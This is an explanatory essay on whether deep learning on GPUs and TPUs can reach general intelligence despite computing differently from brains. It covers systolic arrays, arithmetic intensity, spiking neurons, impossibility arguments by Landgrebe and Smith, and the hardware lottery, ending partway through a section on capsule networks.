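# Is deep learning on GPUs and TPUs a dead end for general intelligence because it computes differently from brains?

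## What the claim says, and how accelerators and brains compute

Nearly every well-known AI system of the 2020s, including chatbots and image generators, is a deep neural network. Such a network is a very large arithmetic formula, arranged in layers, whose constants a computer has tuned on examples. Companies train and run these networks on accelerators, which are chips that do many identical arithmetic operations at once. The two main kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made to draw images on screens, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designed for neural networks.

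Unlike an accelerator, a brain has cells that send brief electrical pulses at irregular times, stores its memories largely in the connections between those cells, and keeps changing those connections as it works. Some people conclude that AI on accelerators cannot reach general intelligence, however many chips it uses, because the chips carry out a different kind of computation from the brain's. Others answer that abilities have risen with computing power whether or not the machine resembles a brain.

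### Four readings of "dead end"

People who call accelerators a dead end mean at least four different things, and evidence against one of them may leave the rest standing.

The *impossibility claim* is that no program running on an accelerator could ever be generally intelligent. The claim is about what is possible in principle, so cheaper chips and better algorithms are irrelevant to it. A single generally intelligent program on an accelerator would refute it. Its defenders must argue that intelligence depends on some physical property that a program cannot reproduce.

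The *cost claim* is that accelerators could achieve general intelligence in principle, but only with more chips or energy than anyone could supply. The dispute is about how many chips and how much energy it would take, and whether an AI has to copy the brain's work at all.

The *selection claim* is that researchers pursue ideas that run well on accelerators, because these get quick experiments and good results, and drop ideas that run badly, so the whole field may end up refining methods that will stall. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this effect the hardware lottery. Engineers who build large models recognize at least the first part of the claim, that hardware affects which ideas survive. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) remark in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, that promising designs routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at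 scale, or because nobody puts in the work to make them do so.

The last claim, the *exhaustion claim*, is that accelerators will stop improving before general intelligence arrives. Tim Dettmers (2025), a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for his work on reducing the memory that models need, defends it in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argues that progress in AI depended on large improvements in GPUs, and that these have run out. He does not object to using chips that work differently from brains.

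To see how different these claims are, suppose a warehouse of GPUs correctly simulated a whole human brain at a millionth of its natural speed. If the simulated brain could think, the impossibility claim would be false, but the slowness would be the strongest evidence yet for the cost claim.

### What counts as general intelligence

The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and adds up the results into a score, where 100% means general intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full or nearly full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores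 describe two particular models and can't be used to judge later ones.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, points out that this one requires parity across every ability, so excelling at some cannot make up for lacking another. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether the system must perform well unprompted or only when prompted.

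General intelligence here means this cognitive standard, which leaves out physical work. Dettmers thinks that is a mistake. He argues that a true AGI would have to do economically useful work in the physical world, through robots or other machines, and he expects little from robots because data about the physical world cost too much to collect. His definition makes it much easier to defend the claim that deep learning on GPUs and TPUs is a dead end. But a shortage of robot data would also hold back a machine with brain-like chips, so it is poor evidence that GPUs and TPUs compute in the wrong way.

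### What the chips have to compute

An artificial neuron multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs. Its weights form a table, or matrix, so running the layer means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs, or vector. If the layer processes 500 of these vectors at once, they form a matrix too, and the layer multiplies one matrix by another. Google Cloud notes that this multiplication is often the part of running a trained network that takes the most computation. Matrix arithmetic that uses every entry is called dense linear algebra.

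Training sets the weights, and the standard procedure for it is backpropagation. The computer sends a batch of examples forward through the layers and expresses the error of the output as a single number $L$, the loss. Then it works back from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how $L$ would respond to a slight change in each weight. Every weight $w$ moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

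$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this with fresh batches, perhaps millions of times. The backward half consists of matrix multiplications too. If a layer computes $y = Wx$, the error signal travels back through it as $W^{T}$ times the error at $y$, and the correction to $W$ is the product of that error and $x$, summed over the batch. A chip that is good at running a network is therefore, give or take its number formats and memory, good at training one.

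Most large language models (programs that learn to predict text) use a network design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Two operations then alternate for dozens of layers. In attention, the network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in a weighted average of their contents. Then a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. Dettmers describes the pair as pooling distant information into a local neighbourhood and then computing associations there. During training the full text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of positions at once as the rows of a large matrix, but during generation the model must finish each token before starting the next.

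### From graphics chips to matrix units

Rendering a picture means running much the same short program for millions of pixels, so GPU makers filled their chips with many simple arithmetic units. Bhattacharyya and Wolf (2025) note in *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* that programmers later applied these chips to many other algorithms. This was awkward at first because they had to express their calculations in the terms of graphics software. *GPU Essentials*, a short technical guide, dates the change to 2006, when NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 combined graphics and general computing in one design that people could program in C through a system called CUDA. Dettmers credits an early piece of CUDA code with making possible AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the present wave of deep learning.

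Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare machines at almost no cost. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks doing the recognition, the company would have to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) recounts this history and describes the resulting chip, which the team designed, built and installed in 15 months. The chip only ran networks that GPUs had already trained. On Google's own workloads, it was on average about 15 to 30 times faster than the GPU and the ordinary processor in the same data centres, and its performance per watt was about 30 to 80 times higher.

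NVIDIA also specialized its data-centre GPUs for matrix multiplication. Since the V100, they have contained tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, traces these cores through the A100 and H100 to the Blackwell generation. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a collection of cores specialized in matrix multiplication and attached to fast memory, a description that also fits a TPU. "Built for graphics" is therefore accurate about the origins of GPUs but out of date. The part of the complaint worth testing is about matrix arithmetic.

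### How a GPU and a TPU do it

A program on a GPU starts thousands or millions of threads, each running the same code on its own piece of data. The chip handles them in groups of 32, called warps. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same moment. If the code branches on a condition that 16 of the threads meet and 16 do not, the chip runs the first branch with half the warp switched off, then the second branch with the other half switched off. The program still gives the right answer, but the warp takes the time of both branches and wastes half its arithmetic capacity. A choice among many branches can waste far more.

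Warps are grouped into blocks, which follow a looser rule. With some exceptions, NVIDIA requires that no block depend on the results of another block in the same launch, so that the chip can run the blocks in any order on however many processors it has. This lets the same program run on a small GPU or a huge one. It also means that GPUs are best suited to large numbers of separate, similar jobs.

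A TPU goes further in the same direction. The core of the first one was a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all. Each cell holds one weight. Numbers enter from the left and move one cell to the right at every tick of the clock, while partial sums move down. Take a grid of two by two cells, with weights $w_{11}, w_{12}$ in the top row and $w_{21}, w_{22}$ in the bottom row, and inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$:

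1. At the first tick, $x_1$ enters the top-left cell, which computes $x_1 w_{11}$ and hands the product down.
2. At the second, $x_2$ enters the bottom-left cell, which adds $x_2 w_{21}$ to what came from above. The first output, $x_1 w_{11} + x_2 w_{21}$, is complete. Meanwhile $x_1$ has moved right, and the top-right cell computes $x_1 w_{12}$.
3. At the third, $x_2$ reaches the bottom-right cell, which adds $x_2 w_{22}$ and completes the second output.

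New inputs can follow directly behind, so in a full-sized grid the work advances as a diagonal wave. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, by analogy with the pumping of the heart. A whole row of multipliers can use a number after a single read from memory. Jouppi and colleagues chose the design because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic does. Control circuits, which determine the processor's next step, took up just 2% of the chip. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes NVIDIA's tensor cores as using a systolic method too, but with both matrices streaming through instead of one staying in place.

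This efficiency comes with rigidity. Loading a new set of weights into the first TPU's grid took 256 ticks, and passing one input through effectively took one more. Changing the weights after every input would therefore leave the grid idle nearly all the time, so it makes sense to send hundreds of inputs through the same weights. The width of the calculations matters too. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose attention calculations work in widths of 64, a common choice for GPUs. Recent TPUs have grids 256 cells wide and work best with multiples of 256. Neither width was chosen because intelligence requires it, but the mismatch means the model runs on these TPUs below their potential.

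### Why large batches matter: arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a job performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How to Scale Your Model*, uses this ratio to work out whether a chip will spend its time calculating or waiting for data.

Consider two square matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, in which each number takes 2 bytes. The product has $n^2$ entries, and each entry needs about $n$ multiplications and $n$ additions, which makes $2n^3$ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, or $3n^2$ numbers, or $6n^2$ bytes. Hence

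$$\text{intensity} = \frac{2n^3}{6n^2} = \frac{n}{3}$$

and the bigger the matrices, the more work each byte supports. At $n = 4096$ the figure is 1,365 operations per byte. Now multiply one such matrix by a single vector. That takes $2n^2$ operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix, about $2n^2$ bytes, and the intensity is about 1 whatever the size.

NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, or about 295 operations per byte. A job that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. Multiplying two square matrices reaches 295 once they have about 900 rows each. Multiplying a matrix by a vector does only 1 operation per byte, so it can use about a third of one percent of the chip's peak speed.

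Processing many vectors together solves this. As long as the batch is small compared with the matrix, intensity roughly equals the number of vectors in the batch, so about 300 tokens at a time will keep an H100 busy. Training batches easily reach that size, but generating text for one person means processing one vector at a time, and each new token needs every weight in the model. *How to Think About TPUs*, from the same textbook, calculates that reading the weights of a 200-billion-weight model spread over 32 TPUs takes about 10 milliseconds, so each token takes at least that long. Companies therefore generate text for many users in the same pass, which lets them read the weights once for everyone.

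Memory also limits neural networks other than language models. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the first TPU needed about 1,350 operations per byte of weights to reach its peak speed, counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation. The networks that made up 90% of its work in 2016 performed between 64 and 200 operations per byte, and four of the six programs the researchers measured were limited by memory. In their survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) also find that moving data now limits neural networks more than arithmetic does. A computer that keeps its memory apart from its processor spends time and energy moving data between them. This problem is called the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

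Moving data slows a chip less when the data is nearby. TPUs have a small memory right beside the grid, with about 22 times the bandwidth of main memory. A job that fits in it needs only 10 to 20 operations per byte to keep the grid busy, but hardly any jobs fit.

### The brain on the same points

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another, range from $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$. The range is wide because researchers can only count synapses in tissue samples and extrapolate. The brain uses only about 20 watts, but comparing its efficiency with a chip's requires estimating how much computing the brain does, and experts' estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

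A neuron combines the effects of incoming pulses and, when its voltage crosses a threshold, fires its own pulse, or spike, which lasts about a millisecond. Spikes are sparse. If each neuron fires once a second, a plausible round number for much of the cortex, only about one in a thousand is active in any given millisecond. If a dense matrix multiplication stepped through such a network one millisecond at a time, 99.9% of its multiplications would be by zero. Neurons also share no common clock, and the timing of a spike can carry information.

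Skipping the zeros is hard because the program must track the active entries, which are scattered and so disrupt the regular flow that a warp or a systolic array depends on. Xu and colleagues report that this irregular sparsity adds overhead and lowers hardware utilization unless both chips and software are designed to handle it. Neuromorphic chips, which are modeled on nervous systems, compute only when a spike arrives, so they can use very little energy when spikes are rare. Xu and colleagues add that this advantage shrinks as spikes become more frequent.

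The brain stores memory where it uses it. A synapse's strength is stored at the synapse and acts on the signal there, without being moved to a separate processor. A TPU briefly does something similar while a weight stays in its cell and inputs pass by, but the first TPU could hold only 65,536 weights this way at once and had to fetch the rest. A brain also processes a single stream of experience, so it can't spread the work of reading its synapses over 300 parallel streams.

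Simulating a brain on an accelerator means multiplying an enormous matrix by a single vector. The matrix is mostly zeros because each neuron connects to few of the others, and the vector is mostly zeros too. This is close to the worst case in the arithmetic above, which supports the cost claim, at least for anyone who wants to reproduce a brain neuron by neuron. It doesn't support the impossibility claim, because multiplying by all those zeros slows the chip down but doesn't change the result. And it may not matter at all for a transformer, because its designers were free to choose a calculation that suits the chip.

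The last difference is that a brain learns while it is in use. Its synapses strengthen and weaken, some within seconds, and the same tissue both acts and learns. Most publicly available AI systems run with fixed weights. They can use what a person told them earlier in a conversation because the text is still part of the input, but the conversation doesn't change the weights. Researchers use the term continual learning for the missing ability, which is to learn lastingly from new experience during use without losing what was learned before. Accelerators can change weights, and they update billions of them at every step of training. Developers stop these updates before release, so GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage doesn't show that the chip is the obstacle.

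## The case that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware

Defenders of the impossibility claim need an argument that covers every program anyone could run on an accelerator. A list of things current AI systems can't do is not enough, because a later program might do them. The most thorough attempt is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument.

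### Minds as systems that nobody can model

In simplified form, the book argues as follows:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
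5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed Landgrebe and Smith's book, counts seven features in their definition of a complex system. For example, a complex system has a steady supply of energy and so doesn't settle down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. Its parts come and go and change roles, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. People can partially emulate such systems, and Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, give the weather forecast as an example. They don't think a partial emulation of the mind would be enough, because even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs thinking.

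Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rest most of the weight on one of the seven features, non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ. They borrow an example from economics in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average across many gamblers grows by 5% a round, since

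$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But a gambler who wins half the time changes their wealth by a factor of $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with \$100, the average after 100 rounds is about \$13,150, but the typical gambler has about 52 cents, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one person.

Landgrebe and Smith then apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a network's average error on past examples, which is useful only if future examples come from the same distribution. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings keep producing new distributions, so nobody can collect a representative sample of them. A network could do very well on its training data and tests and still have no guarantee of doing well afterwards.

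Landgrebe and Smith write that their argument "is not a claim about computational speed or hardware". It would also apply to a program on a neuromorphic chip, and their book denies that people could engineer a new kind of intelligence even from a complex system that is not a machine. If they are right, every approach to building AGI is a dead end, including deep learning on GPUs and TPUs.

### Whether an AI has to be a model of a brain

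"No guarantee" does not imply "impossible." People also learn from a past that may not resemble the future, with no guarantee either. Simon asks whether anyone really copes with a hurricane or a stock market crash. If people cope by using rough and often mistaken models, a computer can do the same. If such models aren't enough, people don't cope either, and it is unfair to demand it of an AI.

William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objects to the word "impossible" in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* One of the book's examples of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about models of complex systems, and show at most that current mathematical techniques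 fail. They reply that success would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that nobody has proposed one. That is a reason to be pessimistic, but it is much weaker than a proof. Rapaport also notes that the book relies on a textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues that describes complex systems as "algorithmic".

The premise that an AGI must emulate the human brain looks even weaker. Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from making another system of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Predicting what a particular person will say next year may be hopeless for the same reason, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Rapaport adds that people's abilities vary, so an AI only has to perform within the human range, and it may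 do so by a different method.

Language models are a partial example of a different route, because nobody gave them equations for a speaker's brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these models are computable and produce mostly correct syntax, but they argue that the total behaviour of a mind will still be out of reach. This is a prediction about how far training can go, and experiments could settle it.

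Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections. The first rests on a theorem that a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They correctly reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. The theorem also assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that intelligence is one. The second objection rests on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. They call this an unproven conjecture and add that applying it to a brain would require the equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody could obtain.

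However, they explicitly don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known, so their position is weaker than the impossibility claim. In their view, a generally intelligent program might exist and an accelerator might be able to run it, but nobody could find it by modelling a brain. They also object that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process and would still be unable to forecast the world around it. But a person is also only one such path and has the same trouble forecasting, so a simulation as intelligent as that person would still be an AGI.

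Landgrebe and Smith also reject rising test scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. They cite OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI's evaluators found that some models could reproduce reference solutions, probably because they had seen them in training, which would inflate scores. But they also found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they checked, including tests that rejected correct programs, which would lower scores. Bad tests make it harder to know what AI systems can do, but they aren't evidence of a limit on what those systems can achieve.

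### New uses that no list could contain

Another argument for impossibility is based on affordances, which are the things an object or place allows a creature to do. A branch, for example, allows a bird to perch. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli argued that set theory can't handle affordances, so no theory built on it could deduce how life will evolve. They and the biologist Johannes Jaeger applied this idea to AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argued that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, and that an algorithm can't find them because nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.

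*Emergence of Organisms* (2020) gives the example of robots that sweep a floor with bumps, which tend to be near the sockets where the robots recharge. One robot hits an obstacle that dents its aluminium body in exactly the right place to fit over the bumps. It can now reach the sockets faster because of a dent that no designer would have listed as a useful part.

The example is good evidence that new uses can't all be listed beforehand, but weaker evidence that algorithms can't find them. A program that simulated the robot, the floor and the collision would need the shape of the metal and the laws of motion, but no entry for useful dents, and the simulated robot would still slide over the bumps. If the robot also had a learning program that favoured whatever got it to a socket sooner, it could come to exploit the dent without a name for it. People similarly have a fixed set of muscles, and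 they find new uses for things by combining the same few hundred movements in new ways. To rule out algorithms, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would have to show that some new uses lie beyond every combination of a machine's basic operations, not just that they are missing from a list made beforehand.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) argues that an organism sets its own goals, that these determine which features of the world matter to it, and that no algorithm can completely capture this process. A floor-sweeping robot looks for a socket only because someone designed it to. This may be a real difference between organisms and machines, but it has little to do with chips, since a neuromorphic processor doesn't have to keep itself alive either. It is also unclear whether general intelligence requires setting one's own goals. A system that matched a well-educated adult at every cognitive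 task would be extremely capable even if people chose all the tasks.

### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make a case about the hardware itself. They call their theory biological computationalism, and Milinkovic summarizes it in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), published by Research in Estonia. They think the brain's computation has three properties that conventional computers lack.

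Computation in the brain is hybrid, meaning it mixes discrete events with continuous change. A spike either happens or doesn't, but it arises from voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly. In a talk on the theory, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* by Milinkovic and Aru, Milinkovic points out that some neurons never spike and instead pass on a graded voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes and uses less energy. Neurons also affect each other without synapses, through the electric fields they jointly produce.

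Brain computation also can't be divided into independent levels. A program can run on many chips because a fixed set of instructions separates it from the circuits. Milinkovic and Aru find no such separation in the brain, where a change in the ion channels of a cell membrane changes the computation. As evidence that the levels are connected, Milinkovic describes measurements of how strongly small-scale and large-scale brain activity are linked. The link was stronger in people who were awake than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, although ketamine did not simply weaken it.

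Finally, the brain's energy supply shapes what it computes. The brain doesn't have enough energy to run separate machinery for every level, so it reuses the same processes across levels. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate", rather than something that runs on top of it.

Their thesis is about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, and they say little about ability. Milinkovic writes that scaling up digital AI may not produce a conscious mind, but he grants that digital systems can become more capable. He doesn't insist on living tissue, either. A synthetic system with the three properties might be conscious, though in the talk he describes them as necessary at best, not sufficient.

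Biological computationalism alone doesn't show that accelerators can't reach general intelligence. The argument needs another premise, which could be that general intelligence requires consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat the two as independent in principle, so that a system could have either without the other. They find that many proposed signs of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence needs. But they take this to suggest that more capable AI systems may become better candidates for consciousness, which doesn't support the claim that general intelligence is out of reach for accelerators.

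The other possibility is that some cognitive ability depends directly on the three properties. Milinkovic attributes two abilities, resilience and adaptive control, to the brain's ion flows and electric fields. But this doesn't show that other systems couldn't achieve them differently. The point about energy is especially weak. The brain may be so tightly integrated because it has to run on very little power, but a data centre doesn't have that constraint. The remaining argument is that a digital machine could not reproduce continuous processes well enough to behave the same way.

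### Why being analog is not enough

An analog computer represents a quantity by the size of some physical quantity, such as a voltage, and a digital computer represents it by a string of digits. Corey Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, argues that the brain is probably analog. His example is a moth whose ear produces spikes at a higher rate when a hunting bat sounds louder. At a low rate the moth turns away from the sound, and at a high rate it makes wild evasive manoeuvres. Maley thinks a digital machine that approximates such a process computes in a fundamentally different way. Whether it can achieve the same results is a separate question, and there is a strong argument that it can:

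1. The voltages and concentrations in a brain stay within limited ranges, and they fluctuate randomly because molecules jostle and ion channels open and close by chance.
2. Differences much smaller than this noise can't reliably affect what happens next. If a voltage varies over 100 millivolts and the noise is 0.1 millivolts, there are about 1,000 levels that the rest of the brain could tell apart, or about 10 bits of information.
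3. The voltage also can't change infinitely fast, so the information it carries per second is finite too. For a signal with power $S$ and bandwidth $B$, and random noise with power $N$, the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the limit is
$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$
bits per second. With a bandwidth of 1,000 cycles per second and a signal a million times as powerful as the noise, that is about 20,000 bits per second.
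4. A digital machine can use steps finer than the noise. A 16-bit number divides 100 millivolts into 65,536 steps of about 0.0015 millivolts each, roughly 65 times smaller than the noise in this example. If that isn't fine enough, the programmer can use more digits and shorter time steps.
5. The program then updates every quantity according to the laws that govern it, adding random numbers to stand in for the noise.

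The simulation will soon diverge from the original brain because small differences grow. But if the brain itself could restart from the same state, its own noise would also send it down a different path. The simulation has to match the probabilities of the brain's possible behaviors, and its errors can be smaller than the disturbances a brain routinely tolerates. An ability that survives the brain's noise should therefore survive digital simulation.

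Theorists have found that analog neural networks with continuous values have what *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* describes as "hypercomputational" capacities, meaning they can do what no digital computer can. These capacities require numbers of unlimited precision, so that the network can store information in the millionth decimal place and beyond. Noise in the brain would erase everything after the first few places, so a brain could not have these capacities.

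Neither being continuous nor having inseparable levels is therefore enough to put the brain beyond digital simulation. If molecular details affect thought, a simulation has to include them, which makes it much bigger but still possible in principle.

### What the argument from noise assumes

The argument assumes that the laws governing the brain are computable. Nearly all the physics that neuroscientists use can be computed to any accuracy they could measure, but whether the assumption holds is an empirical question. The physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding depends on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, the impossibility claim is true of accelerators, and this is probably the clearest way it could be true. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate them. The work can grow exponentially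 with the size of the system, so if the brain relied on them heavily, the obstacle would be the amount of computation needed.

It also assumes that behaviour is what matters. Opponents of conscious AI can reject this, since a simulation might do everything a person does and experience nothing. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the narrower point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one while performing a similar function. Whether performing the function is enough for consciousness is disputed, but it is enough for general intelligence, because general intelligence is defined as cognitive ability.

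Landgrebe and Smith would object that programmers don't know the laws or the starting state that step 5 needs. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that brain simulation is imminent, but noise makes the problem smaller than they suggest. A neuron works despite the random motion of its molecules, so a simulation should need only the details whose effects are larger than the noise, not the exact quantum state of $10^{26}$ particles. Milinkovic and Aru would expect there to be many such details, though nobody yet knows how many. The argument also doesn't cover price, so it doesn't answer the cost claim.

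### What neuromorphic engineers claim

Carver Mead, the engineer who named neuromorphic computing, wrote in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that biological methods are many orders of magnitude more effective than digital ones for many problems, particularly those with messy input. He attributed this mainly to the fact that biological methods compute with basic physical effects, where a digital chip needs many switches, and use relative analog values. He expected analog chips that adapt to their surroundings to use far less power. He did not claim there that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware, although people who build such hardware would have every reason to say so if it did.

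Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues make a similar argument 35 years later in *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (2025). They present neuromorphic computing as a way to run neural networks efficiently, often in devices that have to be small, light and low-power. Both works argue about efficiency, which could support the cost claim but not the impossibility claim.

Milinkovic mentions neuromorphic chips as one possibility, alongside machines based on fluids or fields, but he calls the matter an open question, and neither he nor Aru says that neuromorphic chips are the answer. He has good reason to be cautious, because several of the best-known ones, including IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, produce their spikes with digital circuits. Like the brain, they keep memory close to the processing, but they compute with discrete values, as a GPU does.

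## The case that hardware decides which research ideas succeed

Hardware could decide which research ideas succeed even if accelerators could run every program worth running. If one idea takes a month to test and its rival takes an afternoon, most researchers will drop the slow one and may never learn how good it was. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says that an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

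### How a small lead grows

Suppose two designs for a neural network are equally promising, but one consists of large matrix multiplications and the other of small, irregular steps that take ten times as long on a GPU. In the time a team needs to test 3 versions of the irregular design, it can test 30 versions of the matrix design, so the matrix design improves faster. Programmers then write fast software for it, companies put it into products, and investors pay for bigger experiments.

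Hooker cites estimates from 2019 and 2020 that a new chip costs \$30 million to \$80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and is only worth making if its use will last more than three years. Chip designers therefore design for operations that paying customers already use, and their next chip widens the gap between the matrix design and the irregular one. Everyone has acted sensibly, yet the matrix design would probably have won even if the irregular one had been somewhat better.

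Programming languages can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which are well suited to logical rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most people who studied them had to use lower-level languages such as C++.

### The decades when neural networks lost

Deep neural networks were once poorly suited to the available hardware. Hooker writes that backpropagation was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image. Researchers therefore had most of the necessary methods decades before the field accepted deep networks as promising.

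Hooker blames this largely on the von Neumann bottleneck in the general-purpose processors (CPUs) of the time, which couldn't fetch data fast enough to multiply large matrices. Researchers had called for highly parallel machines since the early 1980s, but most of the specialized machines built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to logic programming. A few promising neural network chips followed in the 1990s but soon disappeared because they had no mass market to fund the next version. Video games later created such a market for GPUs.

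In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. Hooker reports that a year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This comparison is good evidence that hardware affects who can try an idea, because the network ran on CPUs but few organizations could have afforded the experiment. The comparison is weaker evidence about how many of the lost decades were due to hardware, since the 1980s also lacked the huge collections of labelled images that later networks learned from. Hooker accepts that a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once, so better chips alone might not have produced one in 1990.

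Without suitable chips, we would not know that people had undervalued neural networks. Other good ideas may still lack suitable chips, and nobody can tell how many such ideas there are.

### Capsule networks

The best-documented modern case is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in a working form in 2017. A capsule outputs a vector instead of the single number that an ordinary artificial neuron outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as the object's position, size and angle. The designers wanted the network to recognize a face as an arrangement of parts, and to keep recognizing it when the camera moved.

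Each lower capsule votes on what the higher capsules should contain. A capsule that has detected a nose, for example, predicts where the face should be. In symbols, capsule $i$ with output $u_i$ sends capsule $j$ the vote

$$\hat{u}_{ij} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a small learned matrix. The higher capsule then takes a weighted sum of its votes and squashes the result to a length below 1:

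$$v_j = g\!\left(\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{ij}\right)$$

The weights $c_{ij}$ depend on the image. The network computes a provisional $v_j$, raises the weight of each vote that agrees with it, and repeats this a few times. If the nose and the mouth predict the same face, their votes get more weight.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) report that convolutional capsules, which apply this voting at every position in an image, ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs.

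Capsule networks ran badly because a capsule layer has to store every vote separately, so that it can compare each one with the result before setting the weights. In an ordinary convolution, each output is one long sum of products, so a program can rearrange the whole layer into a large matrix multiplication and store only the totals. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) describes the capsule operation as multiplying many small matrices and then combining the products.

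Arithmetic intensity shows how bad this can be. If a capsule has $k$ numbers, each number in a vote takes $k$ multiplications and $k$ additions. Writing that number to memory takes 2 bytes, so the chip does at most

$$\frac{2k}{2} = k$$

operations per byte. With $k = 8$ that is 8 operations per byte, when an H100 needs about 295 to stay busy, so the chip would run at less than 3% of its peak speed. Larger batches don't help, because more images mean more votes to store.

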